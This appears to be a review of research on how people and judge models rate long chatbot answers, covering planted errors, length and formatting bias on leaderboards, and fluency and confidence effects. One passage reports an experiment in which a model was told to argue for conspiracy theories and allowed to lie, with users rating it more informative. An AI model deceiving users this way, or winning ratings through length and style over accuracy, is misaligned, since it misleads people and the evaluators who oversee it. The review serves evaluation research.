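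The patients' result is firmer than the specialists'. The specialists' difference had a p-value of 0.02, and Yan and colleagues set aside another result at 0.03 because they had run several tests. All three specialists also co-wrote the paper, and two of the six raters said towards the end that they could recognise two styles. Nobody independently checked which answers were correct. The specialists are more likely to be right about medicine, but they may have favoured the way their colleagues write.

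In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three newer models each answer 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five doctors and ten laypeople scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average score | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
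| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople trusted all three models almost equally. However, the laypeople rated whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, and were not asked about accuracy. They did tell the models apart in other ways, ranking them in the same order as the doctors did when judging whether the advice gave clear steps to take, and in the opposite order for ease of understanding.

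For ChatGPT and Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the individual answers that doctors found more logical (correlations of 0.50 and 0.45), which suggests that their trust depended on how logical an answer was. The doctors thought the three models were about equally logical, which may be why trust varied so little between them. Trust increased with accuracy only for Gemini. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them as more accurate and complete. These findings are tentative because there were only 30 answers per model, and Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations, of which about two would look significant by chance.

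Patients can notice poor answers, though. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients compared replies from physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. For messages about medical decisions, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were in the two lowest categories of trustworthiness, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. For messages seeking general education, the panel trusted the two about equally. How much expertise a rater needs therefore depends on the question and on how bad the answer is.

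### Where expertise did not help

Experts' choices also correlate with surface features such as length. Xu and colleagues' experts chose the longer answer 68% of the time, while WebGPT's raters did so only 52% to 57% of the time, depending on whether one of the answers was written by a person. This may be because the experts cared about completeness, and a longer answer has room to cover more. A preference for long answers is therefore not a sign that a rater lacks expertise.

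*MedArena* (2026) collected clinicians' preferences between answers from language models. Bold text and lists were associated with winning, even after the researchers controlled for other features. The preferred answers were also longer, but that association disappeared with the controls. Adjusting for style barely changed the models' scores, so clinicians' preference for this formatting had little effect on the overall ranking.

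Raters with more expertise don't always report more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, classed as beginner, advanced and expert, checked a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines for false information. The beginner reported some in 46% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. With only one evaluator at each level, these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their expertise. The expert also reported false information in 17% of the physicians' answers, against 6% for the beginner. The expert may have caught more mistakes or applied a stricter standard. All three still preferred the physicians' answer in at least 97% of cases. By contrast, the ten psychiatrists in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) agreed only slightly in their ratings.

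## Do raters notice mistakes planted in long answers?

In error injection, researchers plant the mistakes, so they know which answer is wrong and can count how often raters prefer it. They don't have to work out who is right, as someone must when patients and specialists disagree about which medical answer is more accurate.

The count is harder to interpret because a vote doesn't show whether the rater missed the mistake or noticed it and disregarded it. Suppose a correct answer beats a faulty version in 60% of comparisons. Perhaps 20% of the raters spotted the mistake and voted against it, while the other 80% saw nothing wrong and split evenly (20 + 40 = 60). But the result would be the same if 40% had spotted the mistake and half of them had disregarded it, splitting evenly like the raters who missed it.

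Ignoring a mistake is sometimes reasonable. One of the faulty answers Wu and Aji used, about how to deal with stress, recommends meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen", an invented name. A rater could suspect that the name is invented and still think the advice is good.

Raters who miss mistakes need more time, knowledge or sources, while raters who notice mistakes but don't mind them need different instructions. Asking raters directly whether a claim is true can separate the two groups, but it also makes them more careful. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study mostly overlooked invented citation details in answers about their own papers until they had a checklist. A direct question therefore tests whether people can find a mistake when they look for one, while a vote tests whether mistakes that nobody has pointed out change their choices.

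### Major errors against half the length

Wu and Aji took a public set of 80 questions for testing chatbots and kept the 40 they thought the general public could judge, dropping mathematics, programming, estimation, role play and creative writing. GPT-4 then wrote six kinds of answer to each question, once in about 100 words and once in about 50. The first kind was correct. The second had one minor factual error, the third about three minor errors, and the fourth about three major ones. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and major errors were false facts and bad advice. The last two kinds were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with bad grammar.

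Each of the 12 answers to a question was compared with the other 11 twice, once on each side of the screen, for a total of 5,280 comparisons over the 40 questions. Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers judge them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. All the workers were from the United States, had completed more than 5,000 tasks and had a success rate of at least 99%. They picked the better answer or declared a tie, and couldn't submit a verdict in the first 20 seconds.

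Twenty other people judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. Wu and Aji call them experts, but what qualified them was a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, not knowledge of the subject of any question, so "graduates" describes them better. These are the Elo scores that resulted:

| Type of answer | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | Graduates, 100 words | Graduates, 50 words |
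| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among the crowdworkers, a 100-word answer with major errors scored 1025 and a correct 50-word answer scored 970. By the Elo formula, the wrong answer wins about 58% of the time. Among the graduates the scores were 892 and 1029, so the correct answer wins about 69% of the time. (These percentages count a tie as half a win.)

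That comparison sets accuracy against length. When both answers were about 100 words long, the crowdworkers did prefer the correct one to the one with major errors, but only by 66 points, or 59% of the time. The graduates preferred it by 270 points, or 83% of the time. If everyone who noticed the errors voted for the correct answer and everyone else split evenly, about 19% of the crowdworkers and 65% of the graduates noticed them. The true shares could be higher, since some raters may have noticed the errors and disregarded them.

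The two groups differed much less in their response to length. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points among the crowdworkers and 133 among the graduates. The crowdworkers therefore probably didn't vote at random, because random votes would have shrunk the penalty for short answers as well as the penalty for errors. Skimming would explain the results better, since a person can see which answer is longer without reading either. The preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, either. Wu and Aji point out that level of detail was one of the rating criteria, and a 100-word answer usually has more detail than one half as long.

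Language errors also affected the two groups differently. Bad grammar lowered the crowdworkers' rating of a 100-word answer by 76 points, slightly more than major factual errors did. It lowered the graduates' rating by 54 points, a fifth of the penalty for major factual errors. One minor factual error made little difference to either group, lowering the ratings by 17 and 25 points. Three of them took 138 points off the graduates' rating, about as much as halving the length did. More errors give a rater more chances to notice one, but a rater may also forgive one invented name and not three.

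### How far to trust the scores

Wu and Aji's table gives no margins of error, but one pair of scores suggests how noisy the results are. Crowdworkers rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short correct answers. A mistake shouldn't improve an answer, so this gap probably comes from chance or from other differences between the texts. The 10-point gap between bad grammar and major factual errors is therefore too small to interpret. The 55-point lead of the long wrong answers over the short correct ones is more credible, since each type of answer appeared in 880 of the crowdworkers' comparisons, though all of them concerned the same 40 questions.

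The graduates' scores are less certain. Their 200 comparisons amount to about three for each pair of answer types. Wu and Aji defend the sample by citing the US Chess Federation, which considers 25 games enough to assess a player, and every type of answer had at least 28 comparisons. But after 30 or so comparisons, a score can easily be off by 100 points in either direction. The 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to dismiss as chance, but the true gap between short correct answers and long wrong ones could plausibly be much smaller than the measured 137 points. It could also be larger, because every score starts at 1000 and moves by a few points at a time, which tends to leave the scores too close together after a short run of comparisons.

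The two groups agreed on individual pairs barely more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.08). Both groups declared many ties, which may have contributed to the low agreement.

Many of the major errors were also absurd, such as the advice about ten cups of coffee a day, which raters could doubt without medical training. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether raters were paying attention, and its results don't apply directly to errors that only a specialist would recognise. If crowdworkers barely penalise absurd advice, they probably penalise plausible mistakes even less. The graduates may have done well because the mistakes were so blatant.

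When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost level with short correct ones, which suggests that many missed the errors. The researchers also had two language models judge the answers. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the mistakes, since it put the correct 100-word answers 621 points above those with major errors. Yet it sometimes chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one even when its written explanation had identified the errors, so a judge can recognise false claims and still favour length. GPT-4 had also written all the answers, which may have affected its verdicts, so Wu and Aji added Anthropic's Claude-1. It too ranked long answers with three minor errors above short correct ones.

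### Asking about one clause at a time

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) asked raters only whether a statement in a summary was supported by the original story, so the ratings did not depend on which qualities raters care about. The summaries averaged 227 words, and the science fiction stories they summarized averaged about 5,200.

The researchers tested candidates before hiring them. Each candidate saw a summary with one clause highlighted and had to decide whether the story supported that clause. The researchers had altered half of the clauses by negating them or swapping one name for another, then checked by hand that the story no longer supported them. Such a change can be small. In one example from the instructions, Retief knocks down Lemuel in the story, but the false summary says Lemuel knocks down Retief.

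Mechanical Turk workers classified 62% of the clauses correctly. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience got 90% right. The Mechanical Turk workers also agreed with one another less, with a kappa of 0.15 compared with 0.71 for the freelancers.

Half the clauses were false, so guessing would have scored 50%. The workers' score of 62% covers both true and false clauses. If they accepted all the true ones, they caught only 24% of the false ones, because the average of 24 and 100 is 62. They could have caught far more if they also rejected many true clauses. The freelancers scored 90%, so they must have caught at least 80% of the false clauses.

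The Mechanical Turk workers may have missed these errors because they misunderstood the story, or because they didn't want to read 5,000 words to check a clause. They can't have been putting style or detail ahead of accuracy, since nobody asked them which summary they liked, and they didn't need specialist knowledge, since the story contained everything required. They held the website's "Master's" qualification and had approval ratings above 90%. Wu and Aji had set an even higher bar for their crowdworkers' record on past tasks, so a good record on such a website evidently doesn't guarantee careful checking.

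Like Wu and Aji's graduates, the freelancers didn't owe their advantage to subject expertise. The researchers hired people with backgrounds in writing, editing, proofreading and teaching. Both comparisons show how much better careful, educated readers can be than typical crowdworkers, but they don't show what specialists such as chemists or lawyers would add.

### What it took to catch the errors

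Raters did well in a later experiment in the same study, classifying 93% of the clauses they checked correctly. Krishna and colleagues had made 50 clauses in summaries false and left 50 others alone. They also adjusted the text around each false clause so that the summary didn't contradict itself. Otherwise, a rater could have spotted an error without opening the story, by noticing that two sentences disagreed.

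Highlighting relevant sentences in the story didn't improve accuracy, though the researchers had expected it to help. Accuracy was 92% whether software or the researchers had chosen the sentences. The highlights did speed up the first few judgments on each summary, before the raters had got to know the story. Without highlights, the median time was almost two minutes per clause for the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall.

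Five raters described their work in a questionnaire. Most thought they had to read the whole story, and four regularly searched it for names and other words. One tried skimming but found it easier to read everything first. Wu and Aji's graduates, by contrast, compared two answers as wholes, spent about two minutes on each pair, and had no source to check the answers against.

However, most people might not reach 93%. The researchers interviewed nine freelancers and recruited the six who scored at least 85% on a qualification test that used the same kinds of alteration. Raters also knew which clause to examine, whereas someone reading a long answer outside such a test has to suspect a sentence before checking it. Half of the clauses were false, far more than a rater would expect in a decent answer.

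Swapped names and negations are also among the easier errors to confirm, because a passage in the story contradicts them. An answer that exaggerates a weak finding or leaves out an important exception may contain no sentence that a source contradicts. A summary can be checked against the story it summarizes, but the rater of an open answer may first have to find a source.

### False answers in a fluent style

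A fluent style can also make up for false content. Radboud University's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research by communication scientists in the Netherlands in which people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The university credits the fluent wording with making the incorrect chatbot so credible. Even so, the equal ratings suggest that readers noticed the errors. If fluency raised the ratings and the errors had no effect, the fluent chatbot should have been rated higher than the curt one. The errors therefore probably lowered its ratings by about as much as the fluent wording raised them.

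A developer choosing between chatbots on these ratings alone would have no reason to prefer the one that gets its facts right. But the finding is about how much style can compensate for errors, and it doesn't tell us whether people notice them.

A conversational manner can have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". People might still trust a conversational answer more when it is true than when it is false. Psychologists were studying why fluent wording makes false claims more believable long before chatbots existed.

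### Where accuracy did make a difference

People sometimes notice planted mistakes even without a source to consult or a highlighted clause. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) recruited 419 people online and showed them answers that were genuine or contained minor or major inventions. Some participants also saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. On average, people rated the genuine answers as the most accurate, followed by those with minor inventions and then those with major ones. Their willingness to like or share the answers followed the same order.

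The warning helped people detect the inventions without significantly reducing their trust in the genuine answers. It could easily have made them suspicious of everything, and raters who lower every score look more vigilant but are no better at telling true from false.

Nahar and colleagues asked people how accurate each answer was, while Wu and Aji asked which answer was better. This may explain part of the difference in results, since asking about accuracy directed attention to the facts. An average ranking in the right order shows only that the errors had some effect, and many people may still have believed many falsehoods.

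Real errors may be harder to notice than planted ones, because nobody wrote them to be wrong. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* describes research in which GPT-3 answered medical questions and four physicians sorted its answers by accuracy. The researchers used 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by doctors. In one experiment, 100 people recruited online rated how valid, trustworthy and complete the answers seemed, and said whether they would follow the advice. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

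An advantage of these errors is that a language model actually made them, but the comparison is less controlled because a doctor's answer and GPT-3's differ in wording, length and tone as well as accuracy. The style of the inaccurate answers may therefore have made up for their mistakes. Participants also had to imagine following the advice. Someone who had the symptoms might read more carefully, or be more eager to believe a reassuring answer.

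False claims can also run through a whole argument instead of a sentence or two. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. People who heard the case for the theory gave the model higher ratings for being informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it, and reported greater trust in AI.

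Participants in this experiment rated the model as more informative when it was misleading them, though the experiment was about persuasion and they weren't comparing two answers to a question. Both the misleading and the debunking versions of the model changed average belief substantially, but large changes were more common after debunking. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

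Costello and colleagues then had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while promoting the conspiracy had little effect. The people who found the misleading model more informative mostly did not pass on what it had told them, which ratings alone would not have shown.

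## How far do length and layout sway ratings?

In Wu and Aji's experiment, halving a correct answer's length lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than major factual errors did. Wu and Aji set those lengths themselves, whereas chatbot answers vary in length for many reasons. Public leaderboards have many votes on these answers, and researchers estimate how much length matters in those votes by adding it to the regression that ranks the models.

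### Adding length to the regression

The method came to Chatbot Arena with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit explains each vote by the strengths of the two models, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$. The extended fit adds a term for length:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the length coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much that difference affects A's chance of winning. The regression estimates $\gamma$ and all the models' strengths together. It can separate the effect of length from model strength because the same models meet many times, and A's answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. If A does better when it writes more, $\gamma$ is positive.

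The lead is relative to the combined length of the two answers:

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where $L$ counts tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then "normalizes" this ratio without defining the word. It probably means dividing by the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a lead across all votes, since the aim was to make the coefficients of different features comparable. In that case $\gamma$ is the value of a lead of one standard deviation. The other reading, that the ratio goes in unscaled, is hard to believe. The ratio can never exceed 1, so with Chatbot Arena's coefficient of 0.249 even an endless answer would beat an equally strong model's answer only 56% of the time.

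Between two equally strong models, an answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in length has a $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$ chance of winning. That is 56% on Chatbot Arena and 54% on *SciArena*, if *SciArena* scaled length the same way. The highest value comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. *SciArena* also quotes a figure for Vision Arena, where people ask about images.

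| Platform | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |

These effects are modest, but so are the gaps between leading models. SciArena's coefficient equals about 24 Elo points, and 25 points separated the top two models on its leaderboard in January 2026. A model that usually wrote longer answers than its rivals could gain a place as a result.

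SciArena's researchers take their low coefficient as a sign of less length bias and more reliable data. Expertise probably explains only part of the low coefficient, since Xu and colleagues' experts also usually chose the longer answer.

SciArena's answers also differed from those elsewhere. Both models in a pair worked from the same 30 passages, and another model removed any formatting. If this made the answers more similar in length, one standard deviation would be fewer words on SciArena than on Chatbot Arena, and the length coefficient would be lower even if raters liked extra words just as much.

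None of the four numbers separates the effect of length from the effect of any extra substance that longer answers may contain. A model may write more on questions it can answer well, and $\gamma$ then includes voters' preference for the better answer in the effect of length.

### Layout and style control

When a regression includes separate terms for style, its scores for model strength estimate how the models would rank if they all wrote in the same style. LMSYS calls this *style control*. It adjusts for length and for Markdown headings, bold text and lists.

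Length mattered most of the four features in the regression, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from a preference for longer answers.

The correction still moved some models a long way. These are their overall ranks in August 2024, when several models shared sixth place:

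| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, apparently owed much of their ranking to style. Controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length did, presumably because it used less formatting than its rivals. Small coefficients can change rankings because a model's habits help or hurt it in every vote, and many models had nearly equal scores.

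Style control can overcorrect for the same reason. LMSYS gave the example of working through a problem step by step, which can make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials to determine how much of the effect is causal.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has since changed parts of the method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena returned its ranking of search chatbots to the plain Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena also found that when a conversation turned into a comparison partway through, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It added terms for both biases in May 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as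 length and Markdown.

### When a longer answer deserves its votes

If people value completeness, they will often pick the longer answer without caring about length at all. The largest collection of preferences on long-form questions suggests that they do value it. LFQA-HP-1M, the dataset that Jahan and colleagues built, has 1.3 million comparisons on about 300,000 questions. These are all nine weights in their regression, which did not include length:

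| Quality | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Completeness and conciseness both have positive weights, which fits voters who want full coverage without padding. WebGPT's raters also often said they chose an answer because it was concise. But the conciseness score is based on lexical density, the share of words that carry content, so a very long answer can count as concise if it is dense.

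Jahan and colleagues suspect that relevance has a negative weight because wordy answers score well on relevance but lose the vote. The negative weight could also be a statistical side effect. Language models scored relevance, coherence and completeness, and if those scores are strongly correlated, a regression can give one of them a negative weight even though people like relevant answers.

About 70% of the pairs in the regression sample are also not ratings in the usual sense. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. This rule guards against the advantage of being visible for longer, but nobody had to read the two comments side by side.

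People in this dataset favored longer answers less than some language models did. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.

Raters' preference for longer answers also depends on the question. On Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of only 0.156 for requests to look up a fact, less than half the overall figure. Answers to these requests averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. If voters simply took length as a sign of quality, they would have rewarded it about equally for both kinds of request. Four researchers who tried SciArena alongside commercial tools made a similar distinction. The long reports from commercial "deep research" tools sometimes held more useful information for open-ended exploration, but one participant complained that such tools overexplain when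 a researcher needs only two or three key papers.

Extra detail can add substance. SciArena's researchers compared two answers that cited the same paper on how children learn words with several meanings. One said that the average number of meanings per word rises quickly and then more slowly. The other, from OpenAI's o3, added that the paper measured this by counting the senses that standard word databases list for each word a child used. A scientist has good reason to prefer the second answer. But the answers also differ on when the slowdown happens, at about 31 months of age in one and about 32 in the other, and the researchers' commentary doesn't mention this. A rater can easily appreciate the added detail but has to open the paper to check the age.

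### More words, more false claims

Longer answers may be more complete but less accurate. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports a test in which a language model wrote to set lengths. In biographies, 94.5% of the claims were true at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of facts, the share fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

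Suppose a biography makes 20 claims per 100 words. The short version then has about 19 true claims and one false one, and the long version has about 90 true claims and nine or ten false ones. Almost 90% of the claims in the extra 400 words are true. The long version is better for a reader who wants to know as much as possible about the person, but slightly worse for one who will repeat a single claim without checking it.

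The larger problem for a rater is the number of claims to check. Krishna and colleagues' freelancers took a median of 41 seconds per clause to check a summary against a story. At that pace, 20 claims take about 14 minutes and 100 claims take more than an hour. Few raters have that long, so they have to take more of a longer answer on trust.

In July 2026 Arena began to measure accuracy directly instead of correcting for style. AI search agents check claims from a random sample of comparisons and estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". An optional ranking combines these results with the human votes, with a default weight of 25% for factuality. Arena argues that good style deserves some reward in a chatbot, and that the main concern is style that hides errors.

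The agents have labelled more than two million claims. In ordinary chat, 87% of claims were true and answers averaged five claims, so there were roughly two false claims in every three answers. Search chatbots had a slightly higher share of true claims, 89%, but they made nearly ten claims per answer, so they averaged about one false claim per answer.

Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual than others. Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can seem comprehensive and win the vote while adding errors. Its own measure is lenient towards such answers because it averages over claims, so an answer with ten false claims out of 100 does as well as one with one out of ten. It is also lenient towards answers that say little, since two models tie if one makes true claims and the other makes none that can be checked. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise unhelpful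 answers.

### Does a longer explanation help people judge an answer?

A long explanation could be useful if it helps readers tell whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people. Participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice or trivia, so each had a known answer, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

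One experiment used explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Each question appeared about equally often at each length, so the longer explanations did not come with better answers.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the analysis favoured there being no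 real difference between the two.

This is better evidence of an unfair effect than any leaderboard coefficient, because the extra words could not have made the answer more correct. But it is narrower, because participants judged whether a brief answer was right rather than which of two long answers was more useful. Most of them also lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions unaided. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

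*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an explanation and a conclusion by GPT-5. For seven of the problems, they had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but kept the reasoning the same. Participants judged whether each response was correct.

| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
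| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct: share who accepted it | 71% | 81% | 79% |
| Wrong: share who rejected it | 25% | 54% | 31% |

Participants' scores depended far more on whether the response was correct than on its length. Much of the gap between correct and incorrect responses comes from people's tendency to agree with the model, which raises their scores when it is right and lowers them when it is wrong. Averaging the scores for correct and incorrect responses corrects for this, giving about 48% for short responses, 68% for medium ones and 55% for long ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

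The advantage of medium length may not replicate. The seven wrong responses were divided among three lengths, with only two or three problems at each length and no problem at more than one, so two unusually easy problems in the medium group could produce the same result. The margins of error for short and medium responses also overlap. Friedman and colleagues conclude that length alone doesn't reliably improve people's judgments. Some participants also noticed that the reasoning was sound but the conclusion suddenly switched, a contradiction that most real errors would not contain.

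Wording that reflected how sure the model was did help people in Steyvers and colleagues' data. A language model assigns a probability to its answer, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. The researchers had varied the wording of the explanations as well as their length, so that one might open with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of the model's actual confidence. When they kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match that confidence, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

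This was a simulation on existing data, and no new group of people saw only matched wording. Matched wording helped participants better tell when to doubt the model, but it didn't help them choose correct answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions.

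## Why do fluent and confident answers pass as correct?

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. One possible reason is *processing fluency*, or how easy a text feels to take in, which people use as a cue to its truth. Another is the *confidence heuristic*, the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Raters may also judge whatever is easiest to judge, such as tone and layout. A good first impression may also influence every score they give, which psychologists call a *halo effect*.

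All four can affect the same rater at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What should make an answer seem accurate | What should weaken the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing fluency | Anything that makes it easier to read, even the colour of the text | Learning that easy text is often false |
| Confidence heuristic | Assertive wording, even if it is harder to read | Seeing how often the source is right, or knowing it has something to sell |
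| Cost of checking | Having errors that take effort to find | Quicker or cheaper checks |
| Halo effect | Any obvious merit, even one unrelated to accuracy | Having different people rate each quality |

### Ease of reading

Schwarz (2023) argues that processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, affects judgments of truth and beauty even when the ease has an irrelevant cause. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested one such cause in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background and varied only the colour of the text. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. The students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often than chance and the harder-to-read ones true at chance level.

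The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If you drew one score at random from each condition, the easier text would have the higher score about 54% of the time. The effect may also be unreliable. In the two online experiments in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, people read high-contrast statements faster but did not find them more believable. After combining these results with earlier ones, the researchers concluded that the effect of colour contrast might be less robust than psychologists had thought.

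Repetition has a larger effect. Across 70 studies, having seen a statement before raised its perceived truth by about half a standard deviation, which means a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one 64% of the time. This could help a common misconception pass as correct even in clumsy prose. For example, WebGPT wrote that the power of thought can make a wish come true, an idea many readers would have heard before.

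Ease doesn't always make people more favourable towards a claim, though. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repeated information can also seem more fake, which suggests that people have learned what ease usually means rather than just liking what is easy. Experimenters have also trained people to take ease as a sign of falsehood, and this worked better when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition.

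Other cues can also outweigh how easy a statement is to process. In an experiment from *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, people's judgments of truth depended on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. Pictures that contained no evidence had no effect, though they should have made the statements easier to process. Raters who compare chatbots usually don't know which system wrote which answer, so they can't rely on the source's reputation and may depend more on the writing.

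For someone who knows a subject, how easily an answer reads can be a useful guide to whether it is correct. People find correct calculations easier to read than incorrect ones, presumably because errors stand out to anyone who can do arithmetic. Similarly, the false claim that a diffractive optic works by reflection and refraction should stand out to a physicist but read smoothly to most other people. If a physicist and a layperson both trusted what reads easily, only the layperson would be misled.

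### Confidence

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic as a theoretical model in 1995. Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) with two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard reliable reports about both places and the other knows nothing about them. If people generally express confidence in proportion to what they know, the uninformed friend does well to follow the confident one, even without hearing the reasons. This depends on both friends wanting the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know much more about a car than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount the dealer's confidence.

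To test the model, Pulford and colleagues had 41 pairs of participants judge which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. One person's target closely matched one of the shapes, while the other person's was midway between them, and neither knew that their targets differed. They could discuss the choice before each wrote down an answer. Each earned 40p if both picked the right shape, 20p if both picked the wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

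In a pilot study, people working alone were right 90.5% of the time with the good evidence and 53% with the poor evidence. If one person with each kind of evidence were paired and they ignored each other, they would earn an average of about 20p each per round. They would earn about 31p each if both followed the person with poor evidence, and about 38p if both followed the person with good evidence. The pairs in the experiment settled on the better-informed person's choice in 86% of rounds and on the other person's in 8%.

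In a further experiment, the result was almost the same whether pairs talked face to face or typed messages from separate rooms, so people can convey confidence in writing alone. The better-informed person proposed an answer first in 73% of rounds. But people who often did so were also more persuasive in rounds where their own evidence was poor. A chatbot proposes an answer immediately whether or not it has good evidence.

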